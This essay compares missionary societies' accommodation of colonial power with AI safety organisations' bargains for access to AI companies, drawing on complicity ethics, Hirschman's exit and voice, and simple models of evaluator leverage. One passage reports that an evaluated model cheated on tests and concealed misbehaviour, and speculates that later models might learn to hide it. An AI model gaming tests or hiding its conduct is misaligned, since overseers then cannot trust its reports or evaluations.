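# Giving up principled demands to keep access: missionary history and AI safety organisations

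## What is traded when an organisation gives up a demand to keep its access

Organisations that try to restrain a more powerful body often depend on that body for access. Missionary societies needed permission from emperors, planters and colonial governors to work among the people they meant to help. Staff, evaluators and companies that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) need jobs, data and contracts from the firms and governments that build and use it. In both settings, the powerful party can set conditions on access, and sometimes it requires the other side to give up a moral demand.

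John Smith faced such a trade in 1817. The London Missionary Society, a British Protestant body, had sent him to preach to enslaved people in Demerara, a sugar colony in what is now Guyana. The governor, John Murray, forbade him to teach them, on pain of immediate banishment, as the Guyana Chronicle's *Wallbridge's 'The Demerara Martyr'* recounts; planters most feared that enslaved people would learn to read. The catalogue entry for the *Letter from John Smith, 21 March 1817, George Town* describes the terms as permission "to preach but not to teach". Smith stayed, and about 400 people came to his first service. The Society had already conceded more. In its instructions to him, which it later quoted in a petition to Parliament printed in Hansard's *Conduct of Rev J Smith at Demerara*, it warned that "not a word must escape you" that might make the slaves discontented with their masters or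 their station.

### The parts of the bargain

A principled demand is a condition that a party holds for moral reasons and not as a bargaining position. A red line is a principled demand that the party says it will never give up. Governor Murray wanted Smith to drop his demand to teach. Smith stayed on Murray's terms, so teaching was not a red line for him.

In return Smith got access, which means whatever one gains by staying: presence, information, a hearing, or the chance to help the people affected. The party that grants access is the deployer, a term from AI for the more powerful side, which decides how to build or use a system. It may be a government, a large customer, or the company that employs a safety team. In Demerara, the deployers were Murray and the planters. The harm fell on people outside the bargain. The colony held about 77,000 enslaved people, and none had a say in what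 Smith could teach.

Accommodation, a term from the history of missions, means changing or dropping a demand to keep access. How much a party has to accommodate depends partly on its outside option, which is what it has left if the talks fail. The missionary society had a poor outside option. In 1805 an earlier governor had sent a Methodist missionary straight home for wanting to open a church for slaves. A party that already has access but is unhappy can protest or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

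People who stay often rely on the replacement argument, which holds that refusing changes nothing because someone less scrupulous would take their place. This is a factual claim, and it can be false. When Smith's predecessor moved to the neighbouring colony of Berbice, no worse missionary replaced him, and the station stood abandoned for more than a year. He had been transferred and did not leave in protest, so the episode is weak evidence about refusal, but it suggests that the likely alternative to a compliant preacher in Demerara was no preacher. Even where the argument is true, it does not settle whether the person who stays is complicit, meaning that they knowingly contribute to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

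### Five bargains in AI

Here, a safety organisation means any body whose stated purpose includes preventing harm from AI, including a safety team inside a company, an outside evaluator, or a company that presents itself as safety-focused. Between them, these organisations make five kinds of bargain.

| Who asks | Deployer | What they may demand | What staying secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | The company that employs them | Adequate testing before release; freedom to raise concerns | Inside knowledge and a hand in the work |
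| Outside evaluators | The company whose models they test | Freedom to choose questions and publish answers | Models, internal records, staff to question |
| AI companies | Governments | Limits on what officials may do with a model | Contracts and a hearing on policy |
| AI companies | Commercial customers | Limits on how customers use a model | Revenue and some influence over use |
| AI companies | Investors | Room to put safety ahead of growth | The capital to keep building |

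In the bargain with governments, a supplier's own limits on use conflict with the "all lawful uses" term, a contract clause that lets a government customer use an AI model for anything the law allows.

A recent form of the evaluators' bargain is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside an AI company, under agreed terms on publication. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable when some relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used *Our first phase of embedded assessments* to announce a pilot with METR and three other evaluators.

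One company can be both deployer and petitioner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this. Anthropic is the deployer in that bargain, but it becomes the petitioner when it sells Claude to a government and asks for limits on use. It may then object to the sort of one-sided power that it holds over its own evaluators. The roles may also interact, because a company that has promised its investors speed has less room to grant its safety staff a delay.

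### Custom and power

Much of the missionary argument about accommodation concerned custom, including form, dress, ritual and vocabulary. In sixteenth-century Japan, the Jesuit Francis Xavier asked a convert for a Japanese equivalent of *Deus*, the Latin word for God. He accepted the convert's suggestion, *Dainichi*, then discovered that it derived from the central divinity of Shingon Buddhism. He switched to *Deusu*, but that sounded like the Japanese for "great lie".

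Accommodation to power means keeping silent about a wrong or helping with it. Smith's instructions are an example. A mission that has done well by changing its dress and vocabulary has at least two reasons not to conclude that accommodating power will also serve it well, even though both are ways of adapting in order to stay.

Xavier's mistranslation and the London Missionary Society's silence about slavery differ in two ways. The first is who was harmed. Xavier's error garbled his own message, and he could repair it by changing a noun. A man whom an overseer flogged in 1817 would have got nothing back if the society had spoken out later. The second is what the deployer gains. Xavier's wrong word gave nobody more power over anyone else, but silence about slavery was valuable to planters. The society knew this, and the instructions in Hansard promised that the gospel would make converts "the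 most valuable servants on the estates". A deployer who profits from a concession has a reason to ask for another.

People can disagree about whether a concession accommodates custom or power. Matteo Ricci, the Jesuit who led the mission to China, regarded the veneration of ancestors as custom. Rome judged it idolatry and banned it, then allowed it in 1939. A similar doubt arises when an AI safety researcher calls a danger a "reliability issue" so that engineers will listen. The researcher has accommodated custom if the engineers then fix the danger, but has accommodated power if the milder name helps the company ignore it.

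Contract terms can be just as ambiguous. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the text (METR, 2026). Both sides understood informally that the review was a check for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. An evaluator learns whether a company will use such a right only when it finds something the company badly wants to keep quiet.

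### Laundering harm

An organisation launders harm when its association with a harmful practice makes the practice look acceptable without making it less harmful. In AI the usual word is safety-washing. An evaluator that lends a company its good name and also gets a dangerous model fixed has made a trade, possibly a good one, but it has not laundered harm, because it made the model less dangerous. An organisation can launder harm unknowingly and in good faith, which separates laundering from complicity.

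The charge is hard to prove. Evidence for the first half would be that the deployer cited the association to people whose opinion matters to it, such as legislators or customers, and that those people then worried less. The second half would require an estimate of what the deployer would have done without its respectable partner, based on its earlier conduct or on a similar deployer that had no such partner. The charge would be weaker if the deployer had made a change at the partner's urging that required a real sacrifice, or if the partner had publicly corrected the deployer for overselling the relationship.

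*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff and too little independence for that role, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The evidence included METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote that presenting such an arrangement as a meaningful check was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

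These are good reasons to expect laundering, but they don't show that it happened. Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced that the access had begun, so there was no conduct yet to examine. METR has also done some of the correcting itself, telling readers that its June evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" on which the public could rely. That weakens the first half of the charge, but less than it might have, because the statement is in a footnote, and the people misled by laundering seldom read footnotes.

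### Five questions for every case

A colonial chapel and an AI company's servers have little in common on the surface. Five questions make the bargains struck over them comparable.

1. *What did the organisation give up?* The answer has to include whatever it dropped before anyone asked. Murray forbade teaching, but the society had ruled out criticism of slavery before Smith met him.
2. *What access did that buy?* Promised access and delivered access can differ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee level" access for outside evaluators. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive.
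3. *What did it do with the access?* Being present is not yet a use. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has committed itself to something that outsiders can check: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six inside the company for four months, with public reports and an agreed right to explain the limits of the work.
4. *What happened to those who refused?* They are the nearest thing to a control group. If a refuser lost its place and a more pliant rival took it, the replacement argument gains support; if the deployer came back with better terms, it loses some. The comparison is rough, since those who refuse may be the ones who could best afford to.
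5. *Who bore the cost?* Often it is neither of the parties who made the deal. When Anthropic redacts the evidence behind METR's conclusions, outside readers are the ones who must take those conclusions on trust.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Missions and safety organisations want different things from access. The London Missionary Society told Parliament that its sole object was to spread the knowledge of Christ, and it told Smith that he was not sent to relieve the slaves "from their servile condition". A missionary who never stopped a flogging could still believe that he had saved souls and that the bargain was a success. A safety organisation has no separate goal of this kind, so it fails by its own standard if its access prevents no harm. Missionary defences of staying would therefore need considerable revision before they applied to safety organisations.

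A larger difference is that AI companies build the technology they warn about, whereas the society did not grow sugar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in September 2026 Amodei named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. By November, METR had judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A company gets a hearing from governments and customers by having a strong model, so it keeps its access by continuing the dangerous activity. A closer historical parallel might be a planter who joined the abolitionists and kept the plantation running to have a say in how others ran theirs.

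Outside evaluators are a better match for missionaries because most of them build nothing, but even here the distinction between assessing a company and working for it can be unclear. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

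The harms of AI are also partly forecasts, whereas anyone who visited a Demerara plantation could see what was wrong. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but did not think it could fully automate AI research, and its concern about catastrophe was mostly about later models. Current abilities are hard to measure too. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. It said that a future model with a much cleaner record might worry it more, because that model could have learned to hide what it did. A missionary who saw fewer floggings could take that as good news, but a year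 with little observed AI misbehaviour is evidence for both sides, and people may not agree for some time on who was harmed.

The missionary cases also moved more slowly than the AI cases, and their outcomes are known. Rome confirmed its ban on the Chinese ancestor rites in 1742 and lifted it 197 years later. Altman made his pledge on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI signed its narrower agreements on 16 November. Most of the AI cases offer only opening terms, which either side may revise. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to offer it, but he judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment and hoped it would lead to the fuller access.

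## When taking part in another's wrongdoing can be justified

John Smith did not run a plantation, but his silence about slavery was useful to the men who did. Philosophers call the planters' conduct the principal wrong, and they disagree about how much blame for it falls on someone who only helped. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin, gives one of the most detailed answers. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is "still wrong in itself" but may be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good. The philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks some deals are so bad that almost no gain can justify them.

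### Complicity and its relatives

In *On complicity and compromise*, a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) count people as complicit only if their contribution is at least a potential cause of the wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each of them is fully responsible for it. This group includes colluders, who act on a secret plan. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, it also includes the getaway driver in a bank robbery, even though the driver never enters the bank.

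Conniving at a wrong means tacitly assenting to it, and condoning it means forgiving it. Neither is complicity if it has no effect on what the wrongdoer does. A neighbour who ignores a burglary connives at it. If the burglars learn that this neighbour never calls the police, and so break into another house, the neighbour is complicit in the second burglary.

The blogger georgia15, in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, quotes the book's minimum standard for complicity. A person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another person's wrong act and know, or ought to know, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. They don't have to want the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin compare such a person to a man who gives money to a Scout troop's project, and so contributes to it without joining the troop. By this standard, a missionary who hated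 slavery could still be complicit in it.

### Grading the blame

Lepora and Goodin make the blame for complicity depend on how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as:

`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. The responsibility factor depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and what they knew. The contribution factor includes how necessary the act was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain, and whether anyone could reverse it.

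A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless, because the teller's RF is zero and RF multiplies both halves of the sum. Good intentions give less protection, because they reduce only SP to zero, which removes just the second half. Lepora and Goodin also distinguish how bad an act is from how much blame a person deserves for it. In an example that georgia15 quotes, Jim kills a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he refuses. Jim's act is worse, but Sam is more to blame because only Sam acts freely.

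The formula has no units, so it is better for comparing cases than for measuring them. Oddly, its second half leaves out badness, so sharing the aims of a bicycle thief would add as much blame as sharing those of a murderer, unless SP already reflects how bad the aims are. This matters little for safety organisations, which mostly oppose the harm in question and so would have a low SP.

The blame in the formula is *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum 2011) illustrates this with Oskar Schindler. His factories supplied the German war effort, and his friendships with Nazi officers let him save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. If he had refused all complicity, he could not have protected them.

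Schindler's complicity may still count as a wrong even if he did the right thing. Lepora and Goodin think it is more honest to admit to contributing than to deny any wrongdoing on the grounds that one meant well. Admitting it also has a practical use. Lepora and Millum argue that a doctor whose complicity is justified should still keep it to a minimum, and people who believe they have done nothing wrong have no reason to look for ways to reduce it.

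### The camps at Goma

In 1994, mainly Hutu militias killed between 800,000 and one million Tutsi in Rwanda. When a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated them, the officials and soldiers responsible fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of Rwandans with them, some under threat. Many ended up in camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, where MSF went in July to fight a cholera epidemic. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) describes how MSF staff, after containing the disease, found that the organisers of the genocide controlled the camps, diverted the aid, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and were preparing to reconquer Rwanda.

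Lepora and Goodin take the principal wrong to be the militias' use of refugees as a human shield. The aid organisations did not commit this wrong, but in the chapter that georgia15 excerpts, Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations did more than connive. The organisations knew, or should have known, that the militias would take a share of any aid they supplied. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, asked for lists of food recipients, and militia leaders drew them up. When security got worse, the agency hired 300 people with the power to arrest suspects, and it let the camp leadership choose them.

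Aid workers had not always understood whom they were dealing with. Binet interviewed Nicolas de Torrenté, an MSF administrator at Benaco, a camp in Tanzania that filled up in late April. He remembered the Tanzanian and Rwandan Red Cross distributing food to 150,000 people without a fight, a measles campaign that reached 90% coverage within weeks, and shaking hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer. He could see that the refugees were organised, which made the aid efficient, but he did not realise that the men who had run the massacres had organised them. Under the formula, the aid workers' responsibility was low in May and much higher by the autumn, although they were doing much the same work.

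In November the charities in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the other refugees, but did not get one. MSF's French section left Zaire that month and Tanzania in December, saying publicly that it would not legitimise the perpetrators or strengthen them with supplies. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed care and because they thought there was more to try. The Belgians tried to loosen the leaders' grip on aid, and the Dutch collected evidence to use in lobbying governments. By July 1995 the situation had not improved, and the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave as well. They had closed their programmes by the end of the year.

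Lepora and Goodin judge that medical help at the height of the epidemic was worth the complicity. They give no blanket verdict on the months that followed. They say an organisation should refuse when the harm from its complicity would overwhelm the good it does directly, and that only careful evaluation can show when that is. Both sides within MSF could have accepted this test. The French could point out that the emergency was over and the Security Council had ignored them. In November 1994 the Belgians and Dutch could reply that they had not yet tried their own methods, but by the following July they could no longer say this. Leaving had not broken the militias' control either. The French section left while other sections were still treating patients, so nobody found out what would have happened if all the sections had left together.

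### Margalit's rotten compromises

Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, denies that, for one class of agreements, lives saved can be weighed against power handed to killers. He calls these agreements rotten compromises and defines them as those that establish or maintain a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. Humiliation here means treating human beings as if they were not human. The people who suffer are usually not a party to the agreement.

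Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, praised political compromise in general and was willing to accept even shabby compromises for the sake of peace. He made an exception for deals that support a regime that treats some people as nonhuman, though very few deals do this. He argued that morality concerns how we should treat others simply because they are human. Such a regime attacks that premise, so supporting it undermines morality itself and cannot be treated as one more harm to weigh against a deal's benefits.

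In the lectures, he said one should avoid a rotten compromise "come what may", then called this an overstatement and allowed an exception for a compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. In 2009 he repeated "come what may" without that exception, though he told a questioner that he might accept a deal with an inhuman regime whose nuclear weapons amounted to coercion.

Margalit's main example is the United States Constitution, whose framers accepted slavery in order to form the Union. He asks whether they could have believed in good faith that the Union would end slavery sooner. Even if they could, he adds a time limit of one generation. He calls this the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. He argues that nobody may impose such a sacrifice on living people for the benefit of later ones.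 The Constitution protected the import of slaves for twenty years, and in the lectures Margalit thought this clause pushed his test to its limit. By 2009 he was calling the recognition of slavery a cockroach in the soup, which spoils the whole bowl. The time limit is useful in other cases too, because people who stay in a bad arrangement hoping to reform it rarely say when they would give up.

A review in Commonweal found ambiguities in the test. For example, Margalit suggests that compromising with Stalin was more acceptable than compromising with Hitler. His reason is that Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not reject the idea of a shared humanity, but this distinction would have been hard to explain to prisoners in Stalin's camps.

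### When refusing makes things worse for the victim

Lepora and Millum describe a state that will amputate a prisoner's limb as punishment. If a surgeon refuses to operate, an untrained official will do it in a public square without anaesthetic. They argue that the surgeon may rightly agree, since the prisoner will be better off. They add that a surgeon who acts because the prisoner asked her to, rather than because the authorities did, is complicit only to a low degree.

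A single operation is hardly an agreement to maintain a regime, so Margalit's test applies better to a medical association that promises to supply surgeons for every amputation sentence. Under his 2009 wording, the association would have to refuse and the prisoners would go without anaesthetic, which would be difficult to defend to them. Under the 2006 wording, the association could agree if amputation without anaesthetic is much worse than amputation with it, as it surely is for the prisoner.

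The association would still have to consider whether its help led to more amputation sentences. Lepora and Millum include effects on policy among the consequences that doctors should weigh, and judges may order amputations more readily if surgeons perform them in a clean operating theatre. If the number doubled, the surgeons would make each punishment less painful but take part in twice as many. An absolute refusal is therefore hardest to justify when the number of victims is fixed, and easier to justify when help from respectable professionals would spread the practice.

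### George the chemist and the replacement argument

The surgeon's defence depends on who would do the job otherwise. Bernard Williams gave the standard philosophical example of this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist who needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would have to tell George to take the job. He objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item in the calculation, and makes him as responsible for what the other chemist does as for what he does himself.

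The colleague's prediction that someone else will take the job if George refuses may also be wrong. Lepora and Goodin's concept of centrality helps show how much depends on that prediction. As georgia15 quotes them, one lists the ways the wrong might come about, weights each by its probability, and works out the share in which the helper's act is necessary. If there is a 90% chance that an equally good chemist will take the job, George's work is necessary in 10% of cases, so his contribution is small but not zero. Similarly, a back-up assassin contributes to a murder because the first assassin's gun might have jammed.

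Suppose the other chemist is more zealous and would do a quarter more damage than George. George's refusal then reduces the expected damage only if the chance of the other man taking the job is below 80%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The replacement argument is strongest when a substitute is certain to arrive, will start at once and is at least as capable. It fails if the post stays empty for a year, or if the laboratory has to pay more for a worse chemist or offer George better terms. It can also fail because George's refusal encourages other chemists to refuse. People who use the argument tend to treat everyone else's choice as fixed, and if a whole profession reasoned this way, a laboratory could fill up with people who all opposed its work. George also has to guess how likely a substitute is to step in, whereas experimenters can test how often it happens.

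Executions in the United States offer a real example of a capable substitute. The physician David Waisel has argued that doctors should take part in lethal injections to make them less cruel. *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness* replies that people who are not physicians can insert the line, inject the drugs and comfort the prisoner. If that is right, a doctor's participation changes neither whether the execution happens nor how cruel it is. To claim that staying does good, people who say a substitute would do the harmful work just as well must also show that the substitute would be worse at protecting the victims.

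A true prediction does not remove the complicity either. *An ethical defense of safer supply* reports Gregory Mellema's view that anyone who supplies a key ingredient of a harm is complicit in it. If Red sells Pat the gun for a murder, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought one elsewhere. Lepora and Goodin would agree, but they would count Red's contribution as smaller the easier it was for Pat to find another gun. They would also consider why Red sold it. Lepora and Millum make this point about motive by comparing George with a colleague, Henry, who takes the same job because he wants chemical weapons to work better. Henry is more to blame, even though both men do the same research.

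### Lending a good name

George's employer wanted his skill, but sometimes a wrongdoer mainly wants a helper's reputation. Lepora and Goodin counted the aid organisations' contributions at Goma as "both material and symbolic", because recognition by the UN and the charities strengthened the militia leaders' authority. Margalit thinks that accepting a party as a legitimate negotiating partner can be a larger concession than anything in the final agreement. Lepora and Millum argue that a doctor who attends a waterboarding session is complicit even if she never intervenes, because others can reasonably take her presence as endorsement.

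An organisation's good name can contribute to a wrong because few wrongdoers can act alone. Camp leaders needed donors to keep sending food. A company with a dangerous product needs customers to buy it and legislators to leave it on sale. If a respected organisation's presence makes those people less likely to object, it has removed an obstacle, just as supplying money or equipment would. An organisation that also does some good can still contribute to the harm in this way, though without laundering it.

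Reputation is also harder to replace than skill. A less scrupulous evaluator could run the same tests on an AI model, but its approval would reassure fewer people if the public knew it was less scrupulous. The replacement argument may therefore hold for an evaluator's technical work but not for its endorsement. The endorsement is replaceable too if the audience cannot tell one evaluator from another, because any evaluator's approval would then reassure them equally.

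### One choice under both accounts

In a hypothetical case, a government ministry detains 10,000 members of an ethnic minority each year in camps where guards beat and degrade them, and it uses an AI company's model to choose whom to detain. The company invites an evaluator, Fenwick, to test the model if Fenwick drops its demand to publish what the model is for. Fenwick expects its tests to lead to changes that would keep 1,000 people a year out of the camps. It also knows that the company will show its report to legislators, and it estimates a 5% chance that they would halt the programme for a year if they did not have the report. Refusing would therefore spare 500 people on average, and accepting would spare 1,000.

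Each factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula is rated from 0 to 1. The wrong is very bad (BF = 1), Fenwick acts freely and knows what it is doing (RF = 1), and it does not share the ministry's purpose (SP = 0). If centrality is used as the measure of the whole contribution, CF is 0.05, and so is the blame. This is a real wrong, but Fenwick expects to do a greater good, so accepting could be right overall. If the chance of a halt were 20%, the blame would rise to 0.20, refusing would spare 2,000 people, and Fenwick should refuse. Refusing becomes the better choice above 10%. A rival willing to sign the report in Fenwick's place would reduce the value of refusing.

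Margalit wrote about political agreements between groups and states, so applying his test to an evaluator stretches it. But Fenwick would be knowingly helping to maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Under the 2009 wording it must refuse, whether the chance of a halt is 5% or 20%. The 2006 wording leads to the same answer, because holding 9,000 new people in the camps instead of an expected 9,500 would not prevent something much worse. The two wordings would give different answers if Fenwick's presence stopped the guards from killing their prisoners. Fenwick could then accept under the 2006 wording, but under the 2009 wording it could accept only if it had been coerced.

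With the original figures, the two accounts conflict whenever the chance of a halt is below 10%. Nobody can predict legislators that precisely, and Fenwick, which wants the work, has a motive to guess low. A fixed rule would protect it from this bias, but if the estimate of 5% was right, the rule would also mean an expected 500 more people in the camps. According to Margalit, people with a few fixed rules may feel free to compromise on everything else, or they may come to fear that any concession will lead to the one they must never make. He thinks it is hard to know beforehand which tendency will be stronger.

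If the product were instead a chatbot that its maker wanted to release after too little testing, Margalit's test would not forbid the deal, because a careless release is not a regime of cruelty. Fenwick would have to weigh the harm against the good, and its answer would again depend on guessing what legislators would do without its report.

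## How the power to leave creates influence, and how staying loses it

Fenwick, the evaluator in the hypothetical case above, could only accept the company's terms or refuse them. Most organisations can also bargain for better terms. Their success depends largely on whether the other side expects them to leave if it rejects their demands.

### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman examined this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), starting with why the Nigerian railways stayed inefficient even though lorries were taking their customers. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to mind when customers left. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones most likely to have complained, so their leaving reduced the pressure on managers to improve the service.

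Hirschman thought state schools could decline in the same way, because the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children. But he also argued that leaders take complaints more seriously when the people complaining might leave. Members therefore have the most influence while they can leave but have not yet left. Loyalty can help by keeping critics inside long enough to be heard, though leaders who can count on that loyalty have less reason to listen.

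Suppose five safety researchers ask their company for a change, and the chances that they will resign if it refuses are 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The average is 42%. If the first two resign, the average among the remaining three is about 17%. The resignations may convince the company that the others are serious, but it now has less to fear from them.

Later writers have questioned whether easy exit always helps. *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that people who cannot easily leave may organise instead, so leaders are likely to respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all. Leaders are less likely to respond to members between these extremes, such as most safety organisations, which can leave only by giving up years of work. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models complaints to companies, predicts more of them in markets with few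 competitors, and tests the model on tweets to major US airlines. A dominant airline may earn more from each passenger it keeps, and so have more reason to answer a complaint.

### What a threat to leave can win

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. Let V be the deployer's yearly gain from an organisation's presence, R its gain from the best available replacement, and C the cost of meeting the organisation's demand. Let p be the chance, in the deployer's estimate, that the organisation will leave if it refuses. Agreeing costs the deployer C. Refusing costs it V − R if the organisation goes and nothing if it stays. The deployer therefore agrees when:

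`C < p × (V − R)`

Suppose Fenwick now tests models for an ordinary AI company and asks for extra testing that would cost $5 million. Fenwick's reputation brings the company $10 million a year in sales to cautious customers, and a less respected evaluator would bring $4 million. Losing Fenwick would cost $6 million, so the company will agree to the testing if it is sure that Fenwick would otherwise leave. If the testing cost $7 million, the company would let Fenwick leave.

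Whether Fenwick's threat to leave is believable depends on how much good it could do elsewhere. Suppose Fenwick does 8 units of good if it stays and gets the testing, 3 if it stays without the testing, and 4 if it leaves. Leaving is better than staying without the testing, so the company should believe the threat. Suppose Fenwick then hires twenty people for this contract and drops its other clients, so that leaving would do only 2 units of good. Fenwick would now stay even if the company refused the testing. Fenwick is still worth $10 million to the company, but the company can keep it without conceding anything.

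In practice the company would have to guess, and its guess might change as Fenwick became more dependent:

| Year | Estimated chance that Fenwick leaves | Most the company will spend to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $5.4 million |
| 2 | 50% | $3 million |
| 3 | 20% | $1.2 million |

Fenwick could have won its $5 million test only in the first year. It could regain that influence by finding other clients or becoming harder to replace. If losing Fenwick would cost the company $30 million, a 20% chance of its leaving would justify spending up to $6 million to keep it. If a rival were just as good, V − R would be zero and Fenwick could win nothing, even if it were fully prepared to leave.

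Fenwick might also announce in advance that it will leave unless it gets the testing. This works only if breaking its word would hurt Fenwick, because in the third year leaving would mean giving up 3 units of good for 2, and the company could see this. The model also assumes that the company wants the organisation there, but a company that finds its evaluator a nuisance would be glad to see it leave.

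### Dissenters whom nobody expected to resign

Several senior American officials doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government while it grew. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968), who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, called what happened to them the "domestication of dissenters".

George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, became the government's devil's advocate. As the war escalated, colleagues periodically asked him to make the case against it. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given him a full hearing, but the escalation continued. Thomson played a similar, smaller role and admitted that he enjoyed it when his White House superior called him "my favorite dove".

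Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for later ones, then applied the same reasoning when the later ones arrived. He thought resigning in protest was especially hard in a system where ministers have no seat in parliament to go back to. In the model's terms, these officials had a poor outside option and their colleagues knew it.

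The government also used its doubters to help defend the war to the public. One of Thomson's White House colleagues, with about a decade's experience of Indochina, spent three quarters of his time on public relations, including long meetings with Quakers and other opponents of the war. His superiors thought a man with doubts could best soothe other doubters. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost. This fits the first half of the charge of laundering harm, since the doubters' sincerity made the policy easier to defend.

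It is harder to establish that staying loses influence. Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. His essay is one participant's account, with no similar government for comparison, so it explains how dissenters lose influence better than it measures how much they had. Hirschman discussed the essay in his own book and added that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objection before he makes it.

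### What an approval tells the public

An evaluator that always approves is as predictable as a dissenter who always objects. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, its approval provides no information about what it evaluated.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new AI models are dangerous. Evaluator A approves everything, so a model with A's approval still has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Evaluator B refuses 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Of 100 models, B approves 4 that are dangerous and 72 that are safe. The chance that a model with B's approval is dangerous is:

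`(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%`

B refuses 24 models in 100. An evaluator that refused 24 at random would tell the public no more than A does, because refusals are informative only if the evaluator refuses dangerous models more often than safe ones.

Outsiders may not know whether they are dealing with A or B. A always approves, so a single refusal would rule it out. B would approve ten times in a row only about 6% of the time (0.76 multiplied by itself ten times). If outsiders start by thinking A and B equally likely and then see ten approvals in a row, they should put the chance that they are dealing with A at about 94%.

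B may approve every model it reviews and still be doing its job, because a company that knows B is strict may fix its models before submitting them. Outsiders could tell whether this had happened if B published what the company had changed.

Dependence on access can make an evaluator more like A, because each refusal puts its contract at risk. If the public notices, the evaluator's approval reassures fewer people, V falls, and the evaluator loses even more leverage. Otherwise, the company keeps benefiting from a good reputation without the strict testing that earned it.

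### Shareholders who can vote

Staying has a different value for shareholders than it had for Ball, because they can vote, while he could only make requests that the president could ignore. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models companies that each cause environmental harm worth *h* unless they pay *d* to become clean. Investors weight other people's welfare by λ (lambda), which ranges from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for someone who values others' welfare as much as their own.

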